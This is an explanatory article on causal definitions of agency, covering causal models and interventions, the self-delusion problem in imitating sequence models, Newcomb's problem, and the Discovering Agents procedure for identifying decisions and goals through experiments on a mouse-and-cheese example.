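# Causal accounts of agency and whether AI systems count as agents

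## What is a causal model, and why use one to define an agent?

Causal accounts of agency define an agent in terms of cause and effect. They belong mostly to AI safety research and draw on statistics and the philosophy of action. Researchers in this field often draw a diagram of a system in which some parts make decisions and others measure success, then use the diagram to work out what the system has an incentive to do. This analysis goes wrong if they put the decisions in the wrong place, and they have often assumed without much argument that they put them in the right one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes a test by which, roughly, an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently.

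"Agent" here means a goal-directed system. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who opened a 2023 series of posts on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), describe such a system as one that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. That takes in people, animals and organisations. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a later post of the series, add bacteria and football teams. Calling a football team an agent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness, and the same goes for a computer program. Everitt and colleagues raise the moral standing of artificial agents as a further question. (Software companies use "agent" more loosely, for almost any language model that they have connected to tools and left to work on a task. Such a system may or may not be an agent in the sense meant here.)

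### A lawn, a sprinkler and the rain

MacDermott and colleagues work with a homely example. Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes his grass green, and if the grass did not need water he probably would not bother. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, turn the same lawn into a small model with three variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, and each one here has a rule:

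- Rain: it rains on 30% of days, at random.
- Sprinkler: on if it is not raining, off if it is.
- Grass: green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, otherwise brown.

That is already a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for each that gives its value from its direct causes and some random noise. In this model, all the noise is in the weather. A causal graph leaves out the functions and shows only which variables depend on which. For the lawn, it has arrows from rain to sprinkler, from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass. It has no arrow from grass to sprinkler, because painting the lawn green tomorrow would not change what the sprinkler did today.

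An intervention changes one of the rules from outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention on a variable must override its normal equation and leave the other equations unchanged. Suppose somebody padlocks the tap. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is do(sprinkler = off). The value "off" replaces the sprinkler's old rule, and the rules for rain and grass stay the same. The grass is then green only when it rains, on 30% of days. Under do(sprinkler = on), it is green every day. An intervention can also replace a variable's function with a different one. For example, a gardener who resows the lawn with drought-proof grass changes how greenness depends on water.

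Observing a system can fail to show what would happen if someone intervened on it. Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn on exactly the days when it doesn't rain, so the grass is always green. A neighbour who kept a diary would find the lawn green whether or not the sprinkler ran, and might conclude that the sprinkler does nothing. But P(green | sprinkler off) = 1, whereas P(green | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.3. The two differ because the sprinkler being off is a sign of rain when Mr Jones controls it, but not when somebody has padlocked the tap. The diary would also read the same if the lawn were drought-proof. The neighbour could tell the two lawns apart by locking the tap on one dry day, but not by keeping the diary for longer.

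*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts causal questions into three levels, seeing, doing and imagining. It proves that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open. In the paper's example, an invented population, 74% of the patients who take a certain drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. Doctors in the model prescribe the drug mostly for a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever show, so the patients who get it were already the most likely to survive. Medical researchers avoid this problem by running randomised trials, in which a coin flip decides who takes the drug instead of the doctors.

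Imagining is the level of counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. To work out whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off, Hammond and colleagues first infer from the running sprinkler that it is not raining, so the probability of rain drops from 30% to zero. They then set the sprinkler to off and apply the rule for grass. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass would definitely have been brown, whereas padlocking the tap on a day chosen at random would leave a 30% chance of green grass.

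### Giving Mr Jones a choice

So far, Mr Jones's habit of watering on dry days is just a rule in the model, like the grass's tendency to go brown. To represent him as having a choice, a modeller deletes the sprinkler's rule and lets him choose one. The rule he chooses is his policy, which turns what he observes (rain or no rain) into an action (sprinkler on or off). He chooses it to achieve a high utility, a number that measures how well an outcome meets his goal. Here that might be 1 for green grass and 0 for brown.

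An influence diagram is a causal graph with these roles marked on it. The one for the lawn has an oval for rain, a rectangle for the sprinkler and a diamond for the greenness of the grass, since by convention ovals stand for chance, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Solid arrows run from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass. The arrow from rain to sprinkler is dashed, because it stands for information: Mr Jones looks out of the window before he decides. (If the diagram contains several agents, researchers also call it a game graph.)

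Four policies are open to him. Watering every day and watering only on dry days both keep the grass green all the time, so each has an average utility of 1. Never watering, or watering only in the rain, gives 0.3. The tie at the top disappears if water costs something. Say that a day's water costs a tenth of what a green lawn is worth:

| Policy | Average utility, ordinary grass | Average utility, drought-proof grass |
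|---|---|---|
| Water every day | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Water on dry days only | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Water on rainy days only | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Never water | 0.30 | 1.00 |

With ordinary grass the best policy is to water on dry days. With drought-proof grass it is to leave the sprinkler alone. So if Mr Jones wants a green lawn without waste, and knows what kind of grass he has, resowing the lawn will change his policy. (If water were free, all four policies would score 1 on the drought-proof lawn, and nothing in the model would explain why he stopped. The example quietly relies on his not watering for fun.)

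The calculation also explains why we can say that Mr Jones waters today because the grass will be green tomorrow, without implying that the future causes the past. The graph has no arrow from grass back to sprinkler and does not need one, because Mr Jones is responding to how his grass reacts to water, which is already a fact about the lawn before he waters it.

Researchers draw AI systems the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, now usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a summary for a wider audience, Kenton and colleagues draw the simplest such case. The program observes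 a starting state (chance) and picks an action (decision). The starting state and the action together influence a new state (chance), and the reward (utility) depends on the new state.

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by making a prediction, adding the result to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. They may also connect it to software that turns its text into actions, such as running code or sending a message. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model can learn some things from its prompt, the text a user gives it, as well as from training. What should go in the diamond is much less clear here than with Mr Jones.

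### The firm and the rock

Kenton and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that reasons move an agent to act, and they illustrate it with a firm, which counts as an agent, and a rock, which does not. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, and it would probably charge a different price if its customers were more sensitive to price and it found this out. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would be just the same and water would run past it.

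Behaviour alone, though, doesn't distinguish the firm from the rock. The firm's price is the best one for profit, and the rock's size is the best one for keeping the pipe shut. The rock always behaves as it would if it wanted to block the pipe. Kenton and colleagues raise this as an objection to a definition that Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, which might count a rock of the right size as an agent because it includes any system whose behaviour can be described very briefly by naming an objective.

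Watching for longer would give the observer more evidence, but of the same kind as the neighbour's diary. Customers change, and a few years of records should show prices moving with them. But a recession might make shoppers more careful and also make the firm's supplies cheaper. A firm that added a fixed margin to its costs and ignored its customers would then cut its prices too, leaving much the same record as a firm that had studied the market. And a perfectly shrewd firm in a market that never changed would leave a record as flat as the rock's. To separate these cases, somebody has to change how customers respond while holding costs fixed and see whether the price moves, or else have good grounds for saying what would happen if somebody did.

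So the definition needs a causal model. "The firm would charge a different price if its customers responded differently" is a claim about an intervention that changes how sales depend on price, which is a function, rather than a summary of what the firm has done. As a general claim about the firm, it belongs to the level of doing, where experiments can test it. The claim that the firm chose last Monday's price for the sake of profit concerns one past case, so it belongs to the level of counterfactuals, which are harder to check.

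It also matters that the firm finds out, because nobody can adapt to a change they can't notice. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions that come before an agent settles on its policy from those that come after. Mr Jones can choose a different policy if the gardener tells him about the new grass in time. If the gardener resows the lawn in secret, Mr Jones will keep watering grass that doesn't need it, but he is still an agent.

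### Older accounts of goals

Cybernetics in the 1940s already tied goals to how behaviour responds to the world. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) central to the founding of the field. That essay counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at a goal. It held that all such behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the system's errors. A target-seeking torpedo therefore counts as purposeful, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its movement has no final state to reach.

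Rosenblueth and colleagues described purposefulness as "quite independent of causality", and the causal account differs from theirs on this point. The torpedo corrects its heading as the target moves. But if someone had wired its rudder backwards, it would keep making corrections that took it further off course, because it responds to where the target is and not to how its rudder affects its course. Kenton and colleagues look for systems that respond to how their own actions affect the world.

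Economists and decision theorists have usually defined an agent as whatever chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mr Jones's table is a small example. Kenton and colleagues regard their definition as fully consistent with this view, but argue that it has the advantage of letting an investigator start without knowing the decision-maker or its goals.

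The most similar idea is Dennett's intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a person playing chess against a computer. In principle, the player could predict its moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but neither is practical against a good chess computer. The player does better to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of checkmate.

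In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to further those goals in light of those beliefs. Anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", as he puts it in *Precis of the Intentional Stance* (1988). In the 1971 paper, he says that people can treat chess computers this way without taking any view on whether the computers are conscious.

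Dennett considered a problem for the intentional stance much like the rock. The lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. Their definition deals with the lectern more directly, because the lectern would stay where it was even if the centre of the civilised world moved to another town.

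## What makes an event an agent's own intervention on its environment?

The word "intervention" has two uses in this literature. In the first, an outsider changes a system to see what happens or to control it, as when somebody padlocks Mr Jones's tap. Experimenters can also intervene in this way on the mechanisms behind an agent's behaviour, which is how they test for agency. In the second, one part of the system acts on the rest, as when Mr Jones turns the tap on. Researchers often model this as an intervention too, and they use the same notation for both, such as do(sprinkler = on). But Mr Jones is part of the model. His action depends on the weather, his habits and what he wants, so it isn't obvious why researchers may treat it as though nothing in the model had led to it.

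### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), set out what an event has to be like to count as an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and some event I changes X. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I takes over X completely, so that X stops depending on its usual causes.
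3. If I affects Y at all, it does so only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by a route that bypasses X.

A padlock on the tap normally meets the conditions. It would fail the third if the locksmith trampled the grass on the way in, and the fourth if he came only on dry days. None of the conditions requires a person, so a burst pipe could intervene on the sprinkler just as a locksmith could.

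Pearl's do-operator builds these conditions into the mathematics. A causal model gives the probability of any complete state of affairs by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For the lawn, this is P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(grass | rain, sprinkler). To calculate the effect of do(sprinkler = on), we remove the middle factor and set the sprinkler to "on" in the last one. This corresponds to deleting the arrow from rain to sprinkler on the graph. The operator describes a clean intervention, and Woodward's conditions help us judge whether a real event was one.

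Mr Jones's own watering, which depends on the rain, fails the fourth condition, and that is why his neighbour's diary was so misleading.

### The expert and the imitator

A smaller example shows the difference between acting and observing. A prize is in box 0 or box 1, with equal probability, and Z is the number of the box that holds it. An expert can see Z and always opens that box, so the expert's action A equals Z. An imitator has watched the expert many times but can't see Z.

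If the imitator sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Z = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now the expert leaves and the imitator opens box 1 itself. The rule A = Z no longer applies, because the choice of box depended on something other than the prize's location, perhaps a coin toss. Opening the box doesn't move the prize, so P(Z = 1 | do(A = 1)) = ½.

| What happens | Probability that the prize is in box 1 |
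|---|---|
| The expert opens box 1 | 1 |
| The imitator opens box 1 without seeing Z | ½ |
| The imitator sees that Z = 1, then opens box 1 | 1 |

In the last row, treating the action as an observation or as an intervention gives the same result, because Z is already known and the action adds no information about it. The first two rows would still differ if the expert were unreliable. If the expert picks the right box four times out of five, seeing the expert's choice gives a probability of 0.8, while making the choice oneself still gives 0.5.

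The order of events matters too. If somebody filled the boxes after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one, the imitator could be certain of winning. So the imitator needs to know whether the prize's location affects the choice or the choice affects the location, but a record of the expert's choices and prizes would look the same in both cases.

### When a model takes its own output as evidence

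In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) used a version of this example, with a frog in the other box, to explain a fault in sequence models. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a series, and language models are the most familiar kind. It can imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next action and then taking that action. But the model's own action then becomes part of the series, and if the model processes it like any other item, it will treat the action as the expert's. In the box example, it would open a box at random and then predict with certainty that it contains the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

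Ortega and colleagues also tested an imitator on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. The imitator isn't told which arm is best, and for twenty rounds it samples its next pull from its prediction of what the expert would do. In one version, it treated its own past pulls as the expert's. In two of the three runs shown in the paper, this imitator mostly pulled a wrong arm, and in one of those it pulled the same bad arm nineteen times out of twenty and got five payouts. In the other version, the imitator treated its past pulls as interventions, and by the last five rounds of all three runs it was pulling the best arm nearly every time.

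Six runs alone would be weak evidence, but we can work out why they went this way. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, so seeing the expert pull an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best by 6. A pull that yields no reward should cut those odds to a third, because this happens on 25% of pulls of the best arm and 75% of pulls of any other. An imitator that mistakes its own pull for the expert's applies both factors, so an unrewarded pull doubles the odds (6 × ⅓ = 2). If it starts at 20% for each arm and its first pull yields no reward, its probability that the pulled arm is the best rises to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

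Something similar can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. People who wrote about menus in the training text had usually seen them, so their sentences were evidence about what was on the menu. If the model picks a dish at random and then treats its own sentence as if a person had written it, it takes that sentence as evidence too. The model should treat the customer's words as observations, and therefore as evidence, but its own words as interventions.

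Their proposed remedy changes the training. The model predicts what the expert will do, takes its own action, and continues from there. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training algorithm scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action. A model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. But this method needs an expert available during training. Recordings aren't enough, because once the model departs from what the expert did, they don't show what the expert would have done next. Adding more recordings doesn't help, since the fact visible to the expert is missing from all of them.

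These results date from 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the prominent language model was GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text. They concern imitation when a relevant fact stays hidden. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small if the observations soon reveal that fact, as a long and detailed prompt often will. By the same reasoning, the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly add should weaken the delusion, because a wrong guess gets a low score however confidently the model builds on it. The results are therefore a warning about one way of turning a predictor into an agent and don't establish a permanent limit on language models.

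### Choices that have causes

When the imitator opens a box, something makes it open that one, even if it is only a random number generator. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, illustrates the general puzzle with Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. Nobody concludes that, since he would then be rich, he should hire it. When we judge what someone should do, we consider what would follow from each choice and ignore what would have caused it. Yet we know that choices have causes. Jack, for example, takes the bus because he knows how much money he has.

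Woodward's fourth condition gives part of the answer. It requires an intervention to be independent of the other causes of the outcome, though the intervention can have causes of its own. The coin toss in a randomised trial has physical causes, but they are unrelated to who is likely to recover. The imitator's random number generator is likewise unrelated to where the prize is. Jack's case is slightly different, since his wealth affects both how he travels and how much money he has tomorrow. A neighbour who saw him climb into a limousine would be right to infer that he was rich. But Jack already knows his bank balance, so he learns nothing new about it from his choice, just as the expert learns nothing new about Z from choosing a box.

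The remaining cases are those in which an agent's choice is linked to something the agent can't see. The best known is Newcomb's problem. You can take just an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. If you treat your choice as evidence about her prediction, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. If you treat it as an intervention, your choice doesn't change the chance that the million is there, and taking both boxes always leaves you $1,000 better off.

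Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the long dispute over this problem comes from confusing the two calculations. Both sides could follow the same rule of choosing whatever has the best expected outcome. They differ over the causal facts, because one side thinks that a person who makes a decision thereby intervenes and the other doesn't. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds the idea attractive and explains intervening, roughly, as acting by means that none of the other factors under consideration have caused. The qualification "under consideration" allows a choice to have causes as long as they are not connected to anything else in the model. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock draws a more modest conclusion. According to Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Hitchcock recommends using causal models to make explicit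 what we assume about a decision and which question we are asking about it.

Whether a decision is an intervention in the required sense seems to vary from case to case. In the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser's disposition completely fixes the choice, and the predictor errs only when she misreads that disposition. The choice then has no independent cause through which an intervention could work. The chooser still has a decision to make, as a robot does when its program fixes what it will do. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern agrees that people in some versions of the problem should regard themselves as unable to intervene, and that in others they should be unsure whether they can.

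A further difficulty remains even when the independence is real. Stern asks us to imagine two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. Jim says that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai each have an 80% chance today, and Kim says 40% for each. Both say the two events are independent. If you trust them equally, you should put the chance of bad air at 60%. But if you then see rain in New Orleans, Jim is more likely to be the one who is right, and your figure for Shanghai should rise to 67%. An agent's own choice could mislead it in the same way if it is unsure how likely it was to choose as it did. To fix this, Stern suggests that a real chooser must be certain of those chances. Schwarz preferred to calculate the value of each option separately under each causal hypothesis and then average, which seemed to make interventions unnecessary. In a follow-up, *IDT again*, he reports that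 Stern persuaded him that things were not so easy.

In his later paper, Schwarz takes an engineer's approach and imagines a robot that picks from a list of motor commands, using a database of what each one tends to bring about. One command, for example, usually raises the left arm, but presses it against a wall if one is in the way. The database deliberately omits what leads the robot to pick a command. A robot that linked its choices to their causes might choose a command because it is associated with a desirable past, even though the robot can't change the past. Schwarz suspects that evolution built people roughly like this. If so, the idea that our choices come from outside the causal order is false, but we could hardly deliberate without it.

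### Tracing an action back inside the system

Woodward's conditions define when an event is an intervention, but not whose intervention it is. In an example from Schwarz's blog post, random electrical fluctuations in the chooser's muscles sometimes make a hand reach for one box. These fluctuations are independent of everything else in the story, so they qualify as interventions, but the chooser has no control over them. An agent's own intervention would need to have the right kind of cause as well as being independent of the right things.

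Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, tried to measure where actions come from. They evolved simulated creatures called animats, which move left or right along the bottom of a grid to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. An animat's brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden cells between them, each either on or off. In the basic task, the animat had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. A second group did the same task with only one sensor. A third group had both sensors but a harder task, with four sizes of block to tell apart. In each condition, fifty populations evolved for 30,000 generations.

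The program identifies the earlier cell states that caused each action. For each possible group of sensors and hidden cells, it calculates how much the motors' present state raises the probability of the group's state one step earlier. It counts only the part of this increase that disappears when the group's parts are considered separately. The group with the highest score, measured in bits, counts as the cause. In one case, an animat's left motor stayed off because a sensor and a hidden cell had both been on one step earlier. This cause had a strength of 1.4 bits. The program then looks for the causes of those causes, going back up to fifteen steps or until only sensors are left. The calculation uses the brain's complete wiring, so it accounts for what the brain would have done in other states as well as what it did.

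In the animats with one sensor, hidden cells accounted for a larger share of the causes of actions than in the basic condition, both one step back and over the whole causal chain. With half the sensory input, these animats had to rely more on memory. The one-sensor task was so difficult that only 11 of its 50 populations reached 80% success, and the main comparison uses only those. The animats with the harder task had longer and stronger causal chains than the basic group, but the hidden cells' share was no larger because the sensors also contributed more. An analysis of the wiring alone would have missed some of these differences, since the density of connections into the motors hardly differed between conditions.

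The share of an action that comes from inside is measurable, at least in a brain of eight cells, but it seems a poor test of agency on its own. A wound-up clock would score high because its spring moves its hands, not anything outside it. A system that watched its surroundings closely and responded to every change would score lower, although it might be a much better agent. The clock lacks the dependence that Kenton and colleagues look for, since it would keep ticking in the same way whatever effects its ticking had. Juel and colleagues also had to decide in advance which cells belonged to the animat, and they say that a stricter account of agency would need a way to find an agent's borders, which raises the question of how to describe the system.

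### Defining causes by agents

Some philosophers instead explain causation in terms of agency. Peter Menzies and Huw Price, in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), held that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about the second. On this view, a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy because depriving sailors of fruit would be a way to give them scurvy. Menzies and Price compare causation with colour, which depends on how things look to creatures with eyes like ours. Van Aken's *Causal Interactionism* (2018) traces the idea back to R. G. Collingwood in 1940 and names two standing problems for it. The first is that some causes operated before there were agents, such as the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs. The second is that causation looks uncomfortably subjective if it depends on human agents.

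Free action is also an unreliable basis for defining interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out. A doctor may freely decide to give a patient a pill, and the patient may recover because of the attention rather than the drug. The decision then fails Woodward's third condition, so the recovery doesn't show whether the drug works.

Accepting both this theory and the causal account of agency leads to a circle. The causal account defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, and this theory defines an effect as something that an agent could bring about by acting. Someone who understood neither word would learn nothing from the two definitions. Kenton and colleagues can avoid the circle because they take causal models for granted and can leave it to others to say what causation is. If they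 follow Woodward, they can say that the asteroid killed the dinosaurs whether or not any agent ever existed.

Woodward's own account is also circular, because his conditions use the word "causes", but this circularity is a smaller problem. To find out whether a pill cures people, we need to know that the coin decides who gets the pill and has no other effect on them, and we can know that without knowing whether the pill works. Somebody with no idea of causation could not start from Woodward's conditions, but researchers who want to identify agents already have some idea of it.

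A defender of Menzies and Price has another way out, which is to describe the agent in terms of physics. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, offer such a description, though they aim it at the charge of subjectivity and do not discuss the circle. Their agent is a machine with a power source, an actuator, a sensor and a learning device. The actuator does work on the world, in the physicist's sense of transferring energy, and the world does work on the sensor. Each time the actuator fires, the learning device receives a copy of the signal, predicts what the sensor will register, compares the prediction with the result and corrects itself. When the predictions are good enough, the machine has a model of what its actions bring about. (Ortega and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in animals. The brain keeps a copy of its own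 motor signals so as not to mistake its movements for events outside, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.)

The machine's sensors, actuators and learning device all give off heat and cannot run in reverse, so the machine can only act on what comes later and learn from what came before. Evans and colleagues argue that the difference between cause and effect comes from this asymmetry. Machines with the same three parts would arrive at the same causal claims, and in that sense the claims would be objective, with no humans involved.

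This also helps avoid the circularity. The machine in the physical model is much simpler than an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, since it only has to act, sense and learn to predict. One could use this simple kind of agent to explain causes, and then use causes to identify the systems that pursue goals. Both definitions use the word "agent", but neither depends on the other. The weak point is that Evans and colleagues describe the actuator as a device that the agent controls, and control is hard to define without mentioning causes. They would have to replace that description with one that uses only energy and heat.

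They accept that there would be no causal relations without agents of some kind, so the dinosaurs are still a problem for their view. They also accept that agents with different bodies could disagree about causes. A machine that had only a lamp and a light detector would find causal relations among things that affect light and miss all the others. And if heat spread in the reverse direction in some distant region of the universe, agents there would regard what we call effects as causes. They and we might then disagree about whether a system responds to the effects of its actions, because we would disagree about which events were the effects.

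## How can experiments show which part of a system is an agent?

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an experimenter can test whether a system is an agent by changing what its actions bring about, making sure the system can find out, and seeing whether its way of acting changes. Their paper *Discovering Agents*, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, turns this test into a procedure made of two algorithms. The experimenter starts with a list of variables, without knowing which are decisions or goals, and finishes with an influence diagram that marks both. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, some of them very demanding.

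### A mouse on the ice

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

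A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it slips and the cheese happens to be on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Together these give a success rate of 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. If the experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap and the best policy flips. Ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side has the same effect:

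| Mouse lands where it chose (p) | Cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Choosing right has a higher chance of success than choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 in the top row. The better choice changes only when p or q crosses one half. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 90% to 60%, choosing right still succeeds 55% of the time, so a mouse that wants the cheese should still choose right. An experimenter who tried only this change might conclude that the mouse goes right wherever the cheese is likely to be. The lack of a response is evidence against agency only if the change was large enough to alter the best choice for something with that goal.

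### What happens, and how it depends on its causes

The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are what Kenton and colleagues call object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has exactly one mechanism variable, which describes how it depends on its object-level causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, p, the mechanism for its success is the usual location of the cheese, q, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy.

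A mechanised causal graph shows both object-level and mechanism variables. For the mouse, the object-level arrows run from choice to position and from position to cheese. Each mechanism also has an arrow to its own variable. The arrows between mechanisms make the graph useful. Here they run from the ice and the cheese's usual location to the mouse's policy. They point the opposite way to the object-level arrows because the mouse, like Mr Jones, responds to how things work and not to future events. Only the mechanism part of the graph may contain loops, which arise when, for example, two rival firms each adapt their pricing policy to the other's.

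Kenton and colleagues adapted these graphs from game theory. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the modeller already knows who the players are, and the mechanisms are either decision rules or parameters. Arrows run into a decision rule because a player normally chooses it based on the parameters and the other players' rules. Kenton and colleagues removed the labels marking variables as decisions or utilities, then tried to recover the labels by experiment.

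An experimenter can intervene on a variable's mechanism or at the object level, on the variable itself, but the system can adapt only to changes in mechanisms. Suppose the mouse plays the game repeatedly and learns only between rounds. The experimenter intervenes on the cheese's mechanism by moving the supply of cheese for all future rounds, then waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. The experimenter intervenes at the object level by letting the mouse finish learning, then picking it up in a single round and putting it in the left-hand square. The mouse can't prepare for this, so its policy stays the same. Measuring the policy also takes many rounds (strictly, Kenton and colleagues note, infinitely many). With people, experimenters can often skip the repeated rounds and tell them what has changed. Thermostats and policies that have finished training can't adapt even to a lasting change,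 so whether they count as agents depends on whether the system is taken to include the process that made them.

### Is position a goal or only a means?

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse presumably wants only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two with a terminal edge, an arrow showing that a decision responds to a variable for that variable's own sake.

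To test for one, the experimenter has to cut some of the causal links in the system. That means changing a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its object-level causes, and letting the system learn of the change. For example, the experimenter could feed the mouse on the toss of a coin, wherever it ended up. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

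- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything that W affects.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut V off from everything that V affects.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy is terminal because it passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the first test has no downstream effects to cut, and the policy still changes when the cheese moves. In the second test, the experimenter cuts the link from the mouse's choice to its position, perhaps by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to choose differently, so its policy doesn't change.

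The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the test. Position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the experimenter removes that link by feeding the mouse based on a coin toss. Both choices now bring food half the time, however slippery the floor is, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. It cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. If the right-hand square were also warm and the mouse enjoyed the warmth, it would keep adapting to the ice even when the coin toss determined whether it was fed, and position would count as a goal too.

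The example of a marble shows why the experimenter needs to cut off the choice as well. If a marble replaces the mouse and the cheese is heavy enough to tilt the board, the marble rolls towards the cheese. When the cheese moves, the marble's tendency to roll changes with it. But the marble would still roll towards the heavier side even if somebody always carried it to a random square afterwards. Its response therefore doesn't depend on where rolling leads, so the arrow isn't terminal.

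Like the marble, a real mouse might fail the test. If it had a strong habit of running towards the smell of cheese, it might keep doing so after running stopped making any difference. The definition in effect requires an agent to stop responding when its response no longer achieves anything, which is more than we usually expect of animals or people.

### From experiments to a diagram

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph. The experimenter picks two variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. If it does, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are thirty ordered pairs to test. To test for an arrow from the ice to the policy, the experimenter might hold q at 0.9 and lower p from 0.75 to 0.25, which flips the policy. With q held at 0.5, no change in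 p would affect the policy. So before concluding that there is no arrow, the experimenter has to repeat the test with the other variables at different values.

Holding everything else fixed also separates direct influence from indirect influence. For instance, if one component of a learning system responds to the world only through another component's output, there is no direct arrow from the world to the first component.

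The experimenter then checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and that no object-level variable affects a mechanism. If either condition fails, the algorithm returns an error. Otherwise, the experimenter runs the two cutting tests on each arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal ones. Given the results of all possible interventions on a system that meets both conditions, the algorithm returns the correct graph, even if the mechanisms form loops.

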